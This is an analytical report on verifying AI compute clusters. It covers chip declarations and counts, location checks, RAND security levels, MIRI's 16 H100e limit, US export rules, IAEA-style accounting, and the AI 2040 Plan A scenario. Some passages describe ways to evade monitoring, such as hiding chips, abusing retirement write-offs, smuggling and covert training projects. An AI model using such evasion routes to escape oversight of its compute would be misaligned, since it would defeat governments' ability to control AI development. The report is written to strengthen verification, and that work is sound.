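Authorities can also compare a declaration with other companies' records. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes Malaysia's trade minister as saying that data centres there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. Officials could then check the imports against chipmakers' sales and the power use against the number of chips.

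No declaration can prove that an owner has no other sites. This is a serious weakness in an agreement between rival states, and it is why Scher, Abecassis and colleagues consider voluntary declarations inadequate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips. Their proposal adds supply-chain records, monitoring of power consumption, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, which are visits to sites that another party suspects.

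### Counting chips and confirming where they are

Inspectors don't have to look at every chip. They can pick serial numbers at random from the declared list and ask to see those chips. If a given fraction of the listed chips is missing, the chance of noticing is:

chance of finding a gap = 1 − (1 − missing fraction)^(chips checked)

Suppose the owner declares 100,000 chips and 1,000 are missing. Inspectors who check 300 chips chosen at random from the list have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If only 10 are missing, they would have to check about 26,000 for the same chance. Random checks can therefore detect the loss of a large part of a cluster with little work, but detecting a few stolen chips takes much more. They also test only the chips on the list, so inspectors have to search the rest of the building for any that the owner didn't declare.

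A count is most informative when it can be compared with an independent record. For example, Nvidia's count of the GPUs at Megaspeed's sites looked suspicious only because Megaspeed had reportedly imported many more.

Any count also goes out of date, so inspectors can use seals and cameras to detect changes between visits, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material. A broken seal shows that someone has opened a rack or a door, and a camera can show what went in or out, but neither shows what the chips were computing. Chips in a big cluster also fail regularly, and technicians have to open racks to replace them. An inspectorate would have to keep staff on site or let technicians break seals and check the repair records afterwards.

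Some chips can help to confirm their own location. A trusted server at a known address sends the chip a request, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server measures how long the exchange took. No signal travels faster than light, so the time puts an upper limit on the distance:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 km away. That rules out mainland China, but the chip could be in Singapore, Malaysia or much of Indonesia. The method can narrow the location to a region but can't identify the building. A slow reply proves little, because network delays can make a nearby chip look distant. The result also depends on the key staying secret, and it covers only the chips that take part.

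### Checking what the chips do

A correct chip count gives the most that a cluster could compute. To find out what it did compute, inspectors can start with the operator's record of when each job ran, on which chips, for whom and for what purpose. They can then compare the record with the cluster's capacity. Over 30 days, 10,000 H100s at 40% of peak 8-bit speed perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. If the recorded jobs account for half of that, inspectors can ask about the other 10²⁵ operations, which are nearly half of GPT-4's estimated training compute.

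The chips may have been idle, which power readings could help confirm. It is harder to tell whether a job the operator recorded as inference was really training. Scher and colleagues want monitoring to begin by distinguishing training from inference. They propose that inspectors at first have continuous physical access to the chips. For medium-sized training runs, inspectors would also check that the developer used only approved methods.

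Mechanisms built into the chips could later replace some of these visits. If Anyone Builds It, a website with a draft treaty and a commentary on each article, cites a 2024 estimate by Aarne, Fist and Withers that less secure versions might be ready within months. Versions that could withstand a capable state willing to cheat in secret but afraid of getting caught would take two to five years. According to the commentary, there was no significant progress in the first year after that estimate. Getting the mechanisms into chips in use would take more time. Aarne and colleagues thought that producing new chips with them might take four years, while the commentary says old chips could be retrofitted in one to two years if authorities are already tracking them.

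Confirming that chips are off is much easier than checking running chips, because a power meter and intact seals could be enough to show that they are off. Checks on running chips also reveal more about the owner's business, such as who its customers are and how it trains models. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their plan.

### Protection and RAND's security levels

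A well-known scale for protection comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by RAND, a US research institute. Anyone who copies a model's weights, its learned numbers, can run the model. RAND defines five security levels (SL) by the strongest attacker that an operator could probably stop:

| Level | Strongest attack the operator can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Attempts by amateurs |
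| SL2 | Opportunistic attempts by professional hackers |
| SL3 | Operations by criminal groups and by insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable state agencies |
| SL5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations |

Evidence that a cluster meets a security level comes from audits of the operator's safeguards and from hired teams that try to break in. A failed break-in shows only that the team couldn't get in with the time and money it had, so these tests can support a claim to SL2 or SL3 much better than a claim to SL5. RAND considered SL5 out of reach with the methods available in 2024.

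These levels describe how well a cluster protects model weights, which may differ from how well it protects its chips. Strong encryption could keep the weights on a stolen server unreadable, but the thief would still have the chips. A thief could also copy weights over a network without touching the hardware. Guards, locked rooms and background checks on staff protect both weights and chips.

A protection standard also has to specify the expected attacker. Companies mostly guard against outsiders and disloyal employees, but parties to an international agreement would worry more about the owner or the owner's government. A company's own guards can't protect chips against the company that employs them, so protection against removal by the owner requires seals, cameras or inspectors that the owner doesn't control.

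### The proposed limit of 16 H100e

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. They argue that AI much smarter than people could cause human extinction, and propose that a coalition led by the United States and China stop its development, possibly for decades. Their proposed agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so a new run of that size would be banned.

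To enforce these limits, the coalition would prohibit any group of more than 16 H100e outside monitored facilities. *If Anyone Builds It* calls such a group a covered chip cluster in its draft treaty, which uses the same limit. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned if their own government and an international agency monitored them. The owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger data centre and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Locating the large sites could take days or weeks, but moving the chips from smaller clusters could take longer because the declared sites might need new buildings first.

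The number 16 comes from the training limits. At 8-bit precision and 50% utilisation, 16 H100s perform:

16 × 1,979 trillion × 0.5 = 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations per second

At that rate, the owner of an unmonitored cluster could reach the level that requires approval, 10²² operations, in about 7.3 days. Reaching the banned level, 10²⁴ operations, would take a hundred times as long, or about two years. The commentary calls these assumptions realistic but optimistic, and measured results support that. At the 39.5% utilisation that SemiAnalysis found for 8-bit training on H100s, reaching the two levels would take nine days and two and a half years.

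The obvious objection is that 16 is too low to enforce. The table extends the calculation to larger clusters and includes the commentary's assessment of how hard they are to find.

| Cluster size (H100s) | Time to 10²² operations | Time to 10²⁴ operations | How hard to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Likely to be challenging |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | May be quite difficult below this size |
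| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Likely to be fairly easy |
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 2.8 hours | Easy |

The commentary accepts that the limit would be hard to enforce, but gives several reasons for the limit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few hobbyists would exceed it, and nobody would do so by accident with a few old games consoles. Training on so few chips also probably poses little risk. Above all, a higher limit would make the banned training runs feasible on unmonitored clusters. If the limit were 1,000 H100e, a cluster just under it could complete a 10²⁴ run in 12 days.

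That last reason is convincing if 10²⁴ is the right threshold for the ban. If governments instead banned runs above 10²⁶, a cluster of 1,600 H100s would need the same two years to reach the limit, and inspectors would have far fewer sites to find. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous. They chose a cautious figure because they consider setting the limit too high much worse than setting it too low.

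The limit has also become stricter in practice as chips have improved. In 2023 a company needed more than two standard eight-GPU H100 servers to exceed it. A single server with eight B300s now counts as about 20 H100e, so any university department or small company that buys one would own a covered cluster. If just 1% of the 31 million H100e sold by mid-2026 were in single servers like this, inspectors would have to find about 15,000 of them.

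The commentary also considers whether the limit might instead have to fall to 8 H100e. One reason is that developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed falls threefold each year. At that rate, keeping the same control over capabilities would mean lowering the limit from 16 H100e to about 5 after one year and to less than one after three. No inspectorate could find clusters that small, which is why their agreement also restricts research into better training methods. Another difficulty is that the limit applies to each cluster separately, so fifty unmonitored clusters of 16 H100s could together perform 10²⁴ operations in 15 days if they lost no time communicating.

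Governments could introduce the limit in stages. The commentary suggests that sites above 100,000 H100e might be declared and consolidated in the first 10 days and those above 10,000 in the next 30. The delay would give inspectors time to build up their capacity, but it would also let owners of small clusters hide them. The commentary compares this approach with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which left underground nuclear tests legal because they were hard to detect.

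The agreement would also cover new chips, since otherwise each year's production could end up outside the monitored sites. A separate article on If Anyone Builds It suggests monitoring the manufacture of high-bandwidth memory and processor dies, then packaging, testing and server assembly. This looks feasible because two or three companies make nearly all the memory, and probably only two or three plants can run the manufacturing process that most AI chips use. Inspectors could tell AI chips from phone chips by their large memory and circuits for matrix multiplication.

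Member states could normally buy chips from one another but could not sell them to non-members. Sales of chipmaking equipment would face stricter limits, even among members, because a country that left the treaty with its own factories could keep making chips for many years, whereas a chip typically lasts only a few. Companies in non-member states could still rent chips in monitored data centres unless the members forbade it.

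Scher and colleagues also argue that old chips will still matter even if new ones soon outnumber them, because the risk depends on the absolute amount of unmonitored compute, which does not shrink when new chips arrive.

They admit that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist and propose building up to it through smaller steps, such as transparency measures.

### Laws and company programmes in December 2026

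The Data Center Validated End-User programme, which some writers call "Verified", was the closest the United States came to certifying foreign AI clusters. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created it in October 2024. It allowed approved data centres to receive US chips without a separate licence for each shipment. According to Export Compliance Daily (2024), applicants might have to describe their customers and security measures in detail, and the host country had to assure the US government that the technology would be safe. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported that the programme was meant to ensure high standards of physical security and cybersecurity. The programme therefore combined declaration and protection, which most later rules treat separately or ignore.

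The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, split the programme's approvals into two kinds, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Companies from the United States and certain allied countries could get one approval for data centres almost anywhere, while others could get approval only for particular places. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, although the law firm Pillsbury noted that it legally remained in effect. The government removed most of it on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The two kinds of approval were part of the rescinded rule, but the status of the original 2024 programme is less clear because it came from an earlier regulation.

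The rule that replaced it, on remote access by Chinese companies, focuses on who uses the chips. According to National Law Review, exporters are supposed to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers and who owns those customers, to show that they did not know of such access. If a data centre can't or won't supply enough information, BIS will presume that the exporter knew of a violation, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Data centres that already provide such access above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

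These records could show who rents a cluster, but they would rarely show what the tenant does with it. Under the rule's main exception, a data centre needs no licence to provide compute that Chinese companies use only for recommending products or content, if the exporter reports the arrangement. Confirming that the compute is used only for this purpose would require checking the workload itself. WilmerHale also questions whether BIS has the legal authority for the whole rule, because BIS had previously told companies that its regulations did not cover providing computing power as a service.

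The rule requires monthly reports on chips sent without a licence to US-headquartered companies in Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, and these reports come close to declarations. Morrison Foerster and WilmerHale both say the supplier must file them, although Katten's summary says the recipient must. If the supplier files them, BIS will learn what companies shipped, but not necessarily what is still at the site a year later.

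The Chip Security Act would go further by requiring checks after delivery. Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen (2026), in *UPDATE 6-US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*, describe it as a requirement that chipmakers track the location of advanced AI chips and tell the government if they suspect diversion. That makes the bill sound stricter than the text that circulated in June. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed a version for the House defence bill that would let the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, including:

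- periodic audits or inventories at the customer's site;
- periodic statements by a US-headquartered company, or another that the department considers reliable, that all its chips are accounted for;
- location checks by timed signals from a trusted server.

Only the audits and location checks could verify a cluster under this report's third condition; the statements would be declarations. The department could also keep a register of each exported chip's location and user, but it would not have to. The text rules out requiring hardware changes for location checks or a built-in way to switch chips off remotely. It exempts chips in the United States, so it would not apply to sites such as SpaceX's Colossus data centres in Memphis.

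Rehman (2026), a blogger who stresses that she has no legal training, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice. This is a good point, because owners who know when auditors are coming can prepare for them, but the department could fix the problem in its regulations. She also criticises the deadlines. The deadline for the main requirement was 180 days in the original bill and is now one year. If the June timetable became law in December 2026, the first checks might not be compulsory until December 2027, and improved mechanisms could take until late 2030.

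The industry has been inconsistent about whether chip tracking is feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. The bill changed little on its way into the defence package, according to Eastland, and was still not law in early December.

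On 30 November, Nvidia announced that neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States would have to use its free Fleet Intelligence tool, as Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that a program on each server collects data about the GPUs and sends it to a service that Nvidia runs. On Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but not on Hopper chips, the tool can also use cryptography to confirm that the components are genuine and that nobody has altered their configuration. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) adds that the tool uses communication delays to estimate location.

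According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, Nvidia plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery, and Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs. That is about as many as Colossus 1 had when it opened, but spread across many customers. Nvidia has not published a timetable for the requirement, an enforcement procedure or any penalties.

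Fleet Intelligence could provide evidence of where chips are and how many there are from someone other than their owner, at least for the chips that report. An authority would still need to decide how far to rely on that evidence, because Nvidia earns money from the same customers it would be checking. The tool is not designed to show BIS what a tenant is training.

### What large clusters are known to meet

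Public evidence shows that dozens of large clusters meet the first condition, documentation. Epoch AI's catalogue listed 86 sites in September 2026, which held an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute.

Declarations are much harder to assess from outside. Elon Musk has published chip counts for Colossus on social media, but that is not a report to an authority. Some owners of foreign clusters have probably given the US government similar details in licence applications, which are not public. These clusters may be declared in practice, but outsiders cannot tell which ones they are.

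Nvidia's count at Megaspeed is the outside count with the most public detail. It covered several sites and left about 50,000 GPUs unexplained. There is no public record of an outsider counting the chips at Colossus, although its owner, SpaceX, has published more than most. Satellite images and power figures make SpaceX's numbers plausible, but they could not show whether a few thousand chips were missing.

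No large cluster is publicly known to have passed an independent check of its use. Many clusters surely have guards, locked halls and encrypted storage, but no operator has published an independent assessment that places a whole cluster at one of RAND's higher security levels. No international body inspects AI clusters, and the agency proposed in MIRI's draft treaty has not been created. Governments may know more than the public about particular sites, especially their own military ones, but a foreign government would have no reason to accept that knowledge as verification.

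## Calculating the verified share and following it over time

Outsiders have publicly checked so few clusters that the verified share is close to zero, and even a rough estimate of the world total is good enough to show that. If the share ever approached 100%, the same estimate would be nearly useless. The formula itself is simple:

verified share = V ÷ (V + U)

V is the compute in verified clusters and U is unaccounted compute, both in H100e and for the same date. A cluster counts as verified here once someone other than its owner has checked its chip count, even if nobody has checked what it is used for. Inspectors can measure V by visiting sites, but nobody can observe U directly.

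### Subtracting from a sales total

Subtracting V from the number of chips sold gives only a rough estimate of U. Suppose inspectors have verified 18 million H100e and the best estimate of the world stock, based on sales, is 20 million. The verified share would be 90%, with 2 million H100e unaccounted for. But the sales-based estimate could be off by 20%, so the true stock might be anywhere from 16 to 24 million. An analyst can rule out totals below 18 million, because inspectors have seen that many. The share could still be anywhere from 75% to 100%, and unaccounted compute anywhere from zero to 6 million H100e.

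More inspections don't help, because they shrink U without making the world total any more accurate:

relative error of U = relative error of the total ÷ (1 − verified share)

The table shows how accurate a 20-million total would have to be for an analyst to know U to within half its value.

| Verified share | Unaccounted compute (H100e) | Accuracy needed in the world total |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18 million | ±45% |
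| 50% | 10 million | ±25% |
| 90% | 2 million | ±5% |
| 98.5% | 300,000 | ±0.75% |
| 99.9% | 20,000 | ±0.05% |

The current error of 13% to 20% is acceptable while the verified share is below about 60% or 70%. No plausible improvement in estimates of chip prices would bring the error below 1%.

The verified total and the world total must also count chips at the same stage, either sold or installed. If chips take one quarter to install, inspectors who had checked every working AI chip in the world in mid-2026 would have verified only 79% of the chips sold. The calculation therefore needs a separate line for chips in transit.

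Another approach is to estimate U from evidence of missing chips. Epoch AI puts the compute smuggled into China by the end of 2025 at 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e. If inspectors had verified 18 million H100e and only the smuggled chips were missing, the share would be 92% to 98%. This range is much narrower than the one from subtraction, and it can't exceed 100%. But it leaves out any hidden chips that nobody has thought to look for, so the true share could be lower.

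### A running account of chips

An authority that wants to know U more precisely has to stop estimating the stock from money and start recording the chips themselves. It can keep an account for each country and each chip model:

expected stock = opening inventory + production + imports − exports − retirements

At the end of each period, inspectors count the chips and compare the result with the expected stock. Here is one invented country's account of its GB300s for one quarter:

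| Entry | Chips |
|---|---|
| Opening inventory | 400,000 |
| Produced | + 40,000 |
| Imported | + 80,000 |
| Exported | − 15,000 |
| Retired | − 5,000 |
| Expected stock | 500,000 |
| Inspected count | 497,500 |
| Unexplained difference | 2,500 |

The difference is 2,500 chips, or about 6,300 H100e, which is 0.5% of the stock. A sales estimate with a 15% error would have been off by up to 75,000 chips, thirty times as many. With serial numbers, inspectors also learn which chips are missing and who had them last. The gap may come from a shipment that was recorded twice or is still in transit. If not, inspectors can use the serial numbers to search for the missing chips.

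Trade entries are a further check, because one country's exports are another country's imports. If the seller's records show 80,000 chips leaving and the buyer's show 78,000 arriving, officials can start looking for the other 2,000 before anyone visits a data centre. Imports and exports cancel in the world total, so only production and retirements change the stock. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes two ways to use compute for verification, controlling the movement of AI hardware and changing the chips' design. A running account requires only the first, so it could cover chips already on sale.

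Retirements are the easiest entry to abuse. If owners wrote off 5% of a stock of 20 million H100e as failed each year, they would retire 1 million H100e. If a tenth of those chips still worked, 100,000 H100e a year could disappear from the account without causing a discrepancy. An authority could close this gap by accepting a retirement only when the owner hands over the chip, so that inspectors can record its serial number and destroy it.

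### What nuclear inspectors do with unexplained differences

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has used accounts of this kind for decades. Nuclear plant operators record all the uranium and plutonium that enters or leaves, and periodically take a physical inventory. The agency calls the difference between the records and the inventory "material unaccounted for".

In plants that handle plutonium as a liquid or powder, this gap is almost never zero. Some material sticks to pipes, some goes out with the waste, and every measurement has an error, so the gap can even be negative. Inspectors check whether it is larger than measurement error can explain. For plants that extract plutonium from spent fuel, the IAEA's standard allows for an error of about 1%. A plant that extracts 8,000 kg a year could have an error of 80 kg, ten times the amount the agency treats as roughly enough for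 one bomb. Accounts alone can't rule out the theft of a bomb's worth of plutonium from such a plant, so the IAEA also uses seals, cameras and frequent inspections.

A large gap doesn't prove theft either. In 2003 Japanese officials disclosed that a plant at Tokai had extracted 206 kg less plutonium since 1977 than calculations had predicted, a shortfall of about 3%. They blamed radioactive decay, losses to waste, and overestimates of the plutonium in the spent fuel. These explanations were plausible, but the shortfall was 25 times the amount the IAEA treats as enough for one bomb.

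Chips are much easier to account for than dissolved plutonium because inspectors can count them one by one and identify them by number, as they do with sealed fuel assemblies. Even one missing assembly needs an explanation, and an account of chips could in principle balance exactly too. With tens of millions of chips there would still be clerical errors, so an agreement should set in advance how large a discrepancy triggers an investigation. That threshold needs to be a fixed amount, like the IAEA's, rather than a percentage. A tolerance of 0.5% would allow 100,000 H100e to go missing from a stock of 20 million and 250,000 from a stock of 50 million, although the larger loss could do more harm.

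The opening inventory is harder, because chips left out of an account at the start won't show up in it later. After South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, the IAEA had to judge whether the country had declared all its highly enriched uranium. Inspectors reconstructed past production from the enrichment plants' operating records and compared it with what they found. Chipmakers' sales and shipping records could serve the same purpose, but many chips have changed hands since the first sale. An account opened today would take much longer to become accurate for old chips than for new ones.

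### How the share changes as the stock grows

Fortunately for inspectors, new chips soon outnumber old ones. Suppose an authority starts with nothing verified and then directs all new chips to verified sites. The stock grows g-fold each year, so after t years it is g^t times its original size. A fraction λ of the new chips escapes, and inspectors find a fraction r of the old ones and bring them into verified sites. With the original stock set to 1, the verified chips are (1 − λ)(g^t − 1) new ones plus r old ones. Dividing by the whole stock gives:

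verified share after t years = (1 − λ)(1 − g^−t) + r·g^−t

The table uses g = 2.6, the growth in the year to mid-2026, and ignores retirement.

| What the authority achieves | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All new chips, no old ones (λ = 0, r = 0) | 62% | 85% | 94% | 99% |
| 98% of new chips, no old ones | 60% | 84% | 92% | 97% |
| 98% of new chips, 80% of old ones | 91% | 95% | 97% | 98% |
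| 90% of new chips, 80% of old ones | 86% | 89% | 89% | 90% |

Bringing in old chips makes a big difference to the verified share in the first year and almost none by the fifth. In the long run the share approaches 1 − λ, however many old chips inspectors find. An authority with limited staff should therefore assign most of them to factories and ports if it can wait three years, and to searching for old chips if it can't.

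Smuggling gives a rough idea of λ under today's weak controls. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 was 480,000 H100e smuggled, or nearly 4% of the compute sold that year. If the same fraction escaped an inspection system, the verified share would never get much above 96%. Inspectors at the factories should do better than export controls that depend on sellers' paperwork. But the 4% covers only chips that went to China, and chips could disappear elsewhere too.

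When the stock of chips grows more slowly, verifying only new chips raises the verified share more slowly. If the stock grew 1.5-fold each year instead of 2.6-fold, verifying every new chip and no old ones would give shares of 33%, 56% and 70% after one, two and three years. Retirement raises the share further, because the unverified chips are the oldest and wear out first, but someone who can't replace hidden chips has a strong reason to keep them running.

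The formula also shows how a rising share can hide a growing problem. The amount of unaccounted compute is:

U = original stock × [(1 − r) + λ(g^t − 1)]

In the third row of the table, an original stock of 20 million H100e leaves 4 million unaccounted for once inspectors have brought in 80% of the old chips. Three years later the verified share has risen to 97%, but unaccounted compute has grown to 10.6 million H100e, because inspectors have missed 2% of a very large number of new chips.

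Even a high verified share can leave a lot of compute unverified. If 98.5% of a stock of 20 million H100e is verified, 300,000 H100e are unaccounted for. At 40% of peak speed, these could match GPT-4's estimated training compute in about a day.

### If production stops

Some proposals would halt chip production. If that happened on the day the authority began work, g would equal 1 and the verified share would equal r. There would be no new chips to outnumber the old ones, so the whole verified share would have to come from finding existing chips.

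If total compute grew 2.6-fold a year for two years, with every new chip verified, and production then stopped, the verified share would stay at 85% unless inspectors found old chips. Finding a tenth of the old chips would add only 1.5 percentage points, because they would make up just 15% of the total. It would have added 10 points if production had stopped at the outset.

A halt stops the unaccounted amount from growing, and that amount then shrinks as chips fail. If 10% of the remaining chips failed each year, 20 million unaccounted H100e would fall to about 12 million after five years. If the verified chips failed at the same rate, the verified share would stay at 85%. An authority that published only the share would show no progress, even though unaccounted compute had fallen by two fifths.

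### AI 2040: Plan A

Plan A, a proposal published in July 2026, aims for a very high verified share from the start. It appears in *AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the research group that wrote *AI 2027*. Under the plan, governments delay AI much smarter than humans until 2040, and countries ensure that each could destroy the other's compute if the deal collapsed. The AI Futures Project calls Plan A a recommendation, not a prediction.

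In the scenario described in ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, the United States and China agree in 2029 to pause developing new models, while companies continue to run existing ones. By 2030 most countries have joined a consortium that governs AI development.

The blog post *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) explains how the two governments would track chips. They would order the few companies that design and make AI chips to supply only licensed customers, and auditors at the factories would check that they did. To find existing chips, officials would start with the giant data centres, which are hard to hide, and trace the rest through chipmakers' customer records. Owners would then move their chips to licensed data centres called whitesites, where the other country's auditors could inspect them and monitor their use. The blogger, who contributed some of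 the scenario's text but speaks only for himself, thinks the monitoring technology would take one to two years to develop.

A whitesite would thus meet a stricter standard than a checked chip count. One idea for the monitoring is to limit how much data can leave each rack, so that a site can run models but can train them only very slowly. Answers to users are mostly short text, but training across many racks requires them to exchange updates to the whole model. At 10 megabytes per second, one full update to a model with a trillion 8-bit parameters would take more than a day. Developers are working on training methods that exchange much less data, so nobody yet knows how large the slowdown would be.

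Plan A aims for an r close to 1 at the start and a λ close to 0 afterwards. Astral Codex Ten reports that the AI Futures Project expects to track down 98.5% of existing chips, leaving 1.5% hidden. The scenario's supplement on covert projects appears slightly more optimistic. According to a passage quoted in a reader's comment on *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (Larsen, 2026), China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% interval) without the United States getting unambiguous evidence. This estimate assumes that China starts one year before the deal and that both sides act competently. The reader gives the median as 1.5 million H100e, and a reply adds that this does not account for any later detection.

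In the scenario, the world stock is about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029. The interval then corresponds to 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e, and the median to 0.75% of the world's compute. In one branch of the scenario, the covert project has only about 500,000 H100e.

The verified share depends on whose compute it is measured against. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the United States could be confident that at least 98.5% of China's chips were in whitesites, but the quoted estimate is a share of the world's compute. If China had a tenth of the 200 million H100e, the median estimate of 1.5 million hidden H100e would be 7.5% of its chips, and the top of the interval would be 14%. The United States could then be confident only that at least about 86% of China's chips were under inspection. The hidden amount is the same either way, but 98.5% is the wrong figure for judging China's compliance.

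Current smuggling estimates suggest that the interval is achievable but demanding. Epoch AI believes 660,000 H100e had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, which would be 0.3% of a stock of 200 million. But if smugglers kept taking 3% to 4% of all new chips until 2029, the smuggled total would reach 6 to 8 million H100e, well above the top of the interval. Plan A's estimate therefore holds only if there is much less smuggling before the deal, or if inspectors find, or China declares, most of the smuggled chips afterward.

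After the deal, the tracked share would depend on whether new chips go untracked. The table compares a hidden stock that stays at 1.5 million H100e with one that stays at 1.5% of the total. The last row uses the largest compute limit that a critic attributes to the plan.

| World stock (H100e) | Tracked share if 1.5 million stay hidden | Hidden compute if the tracked share stays at 98.5% |
|---|---|---|
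| 200 million | 99.25% | 3 million |
| 1 billion | 99.85% | 15 million |
| 100 billion | 99.9985% | 1.5 billion |

The 1.5 billion H100e in the last cell is 75 times all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025. Under Plan A, the stock keeps growing, so a tracked share of 98.5% would be tolerable at first but useless later.

### Objections and replies

The AI Futures Project relies on a hidden project being slow because it has so little compute. Larsen estimates that a tenfold cut in compute makes AI-driven progress in AI research about 6 times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. If the same factor applied to a second tenfold cut, a project with a hundredth of the compute would be about 36 times slower. According to Astral Codex Ten, the group expects a hidden project to need more than a decade to gain a decisive lead. Larsen says team members had different intuitions about hidden projects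 and remain very uncertain.

Some readers object that a better algorithm could make a small amount of hardware enough. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement expects researchers to find a training method so efficient that limits on large clusters no longer help, and wants governments to restrict the publication of AI research. The plan would instead make research public. The scenario's defenders reply that the plan also limits research on more efficient algorithms and lets AI improve mainly through more compute. A hidden project that copied a published algorithm still wouldn't have 100 million chips.

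That reply is convincing if the danger is that one country gets far ahead of the others, but weaker if AI above a certain level is dangerous no matter who else has it. At 40% of peak speed, 1.5 million H100e could repeat the computation used to train GPT-4 in about five hours, however many chips the rest of the world buys.

Verified compute can also be dangerous, because governments could quickly redirect it to dangerous research if the deal broke down. Larsen attributes this criticism to Tom Davidson, who calls the growing stock of monitored chips "dry tinder". A plan that limited the amount of compute would avoid this risk, and Larsen thinks such a plan would also be easier to enforce. The verified share doesn't measure this risk. A world with 200 million H100e and a verified share of 99% has 11 times as much verified compute as a world with 20 million and a share of 90%, though both have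 2 million H100e unaccounted for.

Another commenter would go further and dismantle the chip supply chain, including the factories and their equipment. He estimates that rebuilding it would take 10 to 20 years, and argues that governments are better at controlling physical objects than research. Hidden chips would also be impossible to replace, and he believes most GPUs break after about five years of use. One of the scenario's authors replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that 100,000 hidden GPUs would then matter more. If they were GB300s, they would be worth about 250,000 H100e, or just over 0.1% of a world stock of 200 million. If only a million H100e remained in use elsewhere, the same GPUs would be a fifth of the world's compute. The commenter's guess is that espionage would have a more than 70% chance of exposing a project that used hidden GPUs.

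The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises a different problem. The plan describes at length how to make compute visible but includes little on settling disputes. In the scenario, the American and Chinese presidents settle a disagreement over a training method through bargaining and threats. The essay argues that neither country would leave its economy vulnerable to the other on such terms. A running account of chips would have the same problem. If inspectors can't explain a difference of 2,500 chips, someone has to decide whether it is a clerical error or a violation, and the only penalty the plan describes in detail is mutual destruction of data centres. One of the scenario's authors replied that even a deal without fixed procedures would be better than none, and invited better proposals. That may be true, but thresholds for unexplained differences are among the easier rules to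 agree in advance, and without them each side would have a reason to dispute every count.

The essay also doubts that China would see a need for the deal, since China might not expect to lose the race. The author replied that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want an agreement. Semafor's *View* argues more broadly that the plan reads like a fairy tale in which leaders set aside politics and greed.

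Privacy is the essay's other major concern. The plan has inspectors tap the data passing through the sites to check how chips are used, so they could read what people ask AI systems. According to the essay, the plan would allow up to 100 billion H100e to run models with no promise to delete users' data, but only 100,000 with a full promise. The author replied that Plan A would still work with a much larger private portion. If so, an authority should report the compute in that portion separately, because inspectors would know where the chips were but much less about what they were doing. Counting chips alone requires no access to users' data, which is a good reason to begin there.

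### A quarterly series that could start now

A research group could publish the verified share every quarter using existing data, without waiting for a treaty. The early issues would mostly show how little anyone has checked. The table is a possible first issue for mid-2026.

| Measure | Compute (million H100e) | Share of chips sold | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold | 31 (25–37) | 100% | Sales estimates, assuming an error of 20% |
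| Running | 24 (19–28) | 79% | Installation delay of one quarter (range: six weeks to two quarters) |
| Documented | 14 | 44% (37–55%) | Epoch AI's 86 sites, as of September |
| Declared to an authority | not public | not public | Government files |
| Count checked | about 0.2 | 0.6% (0.5–0.8%) | Nvidia's count at Megaspeed |
| Use checked | none known | 0% | – |

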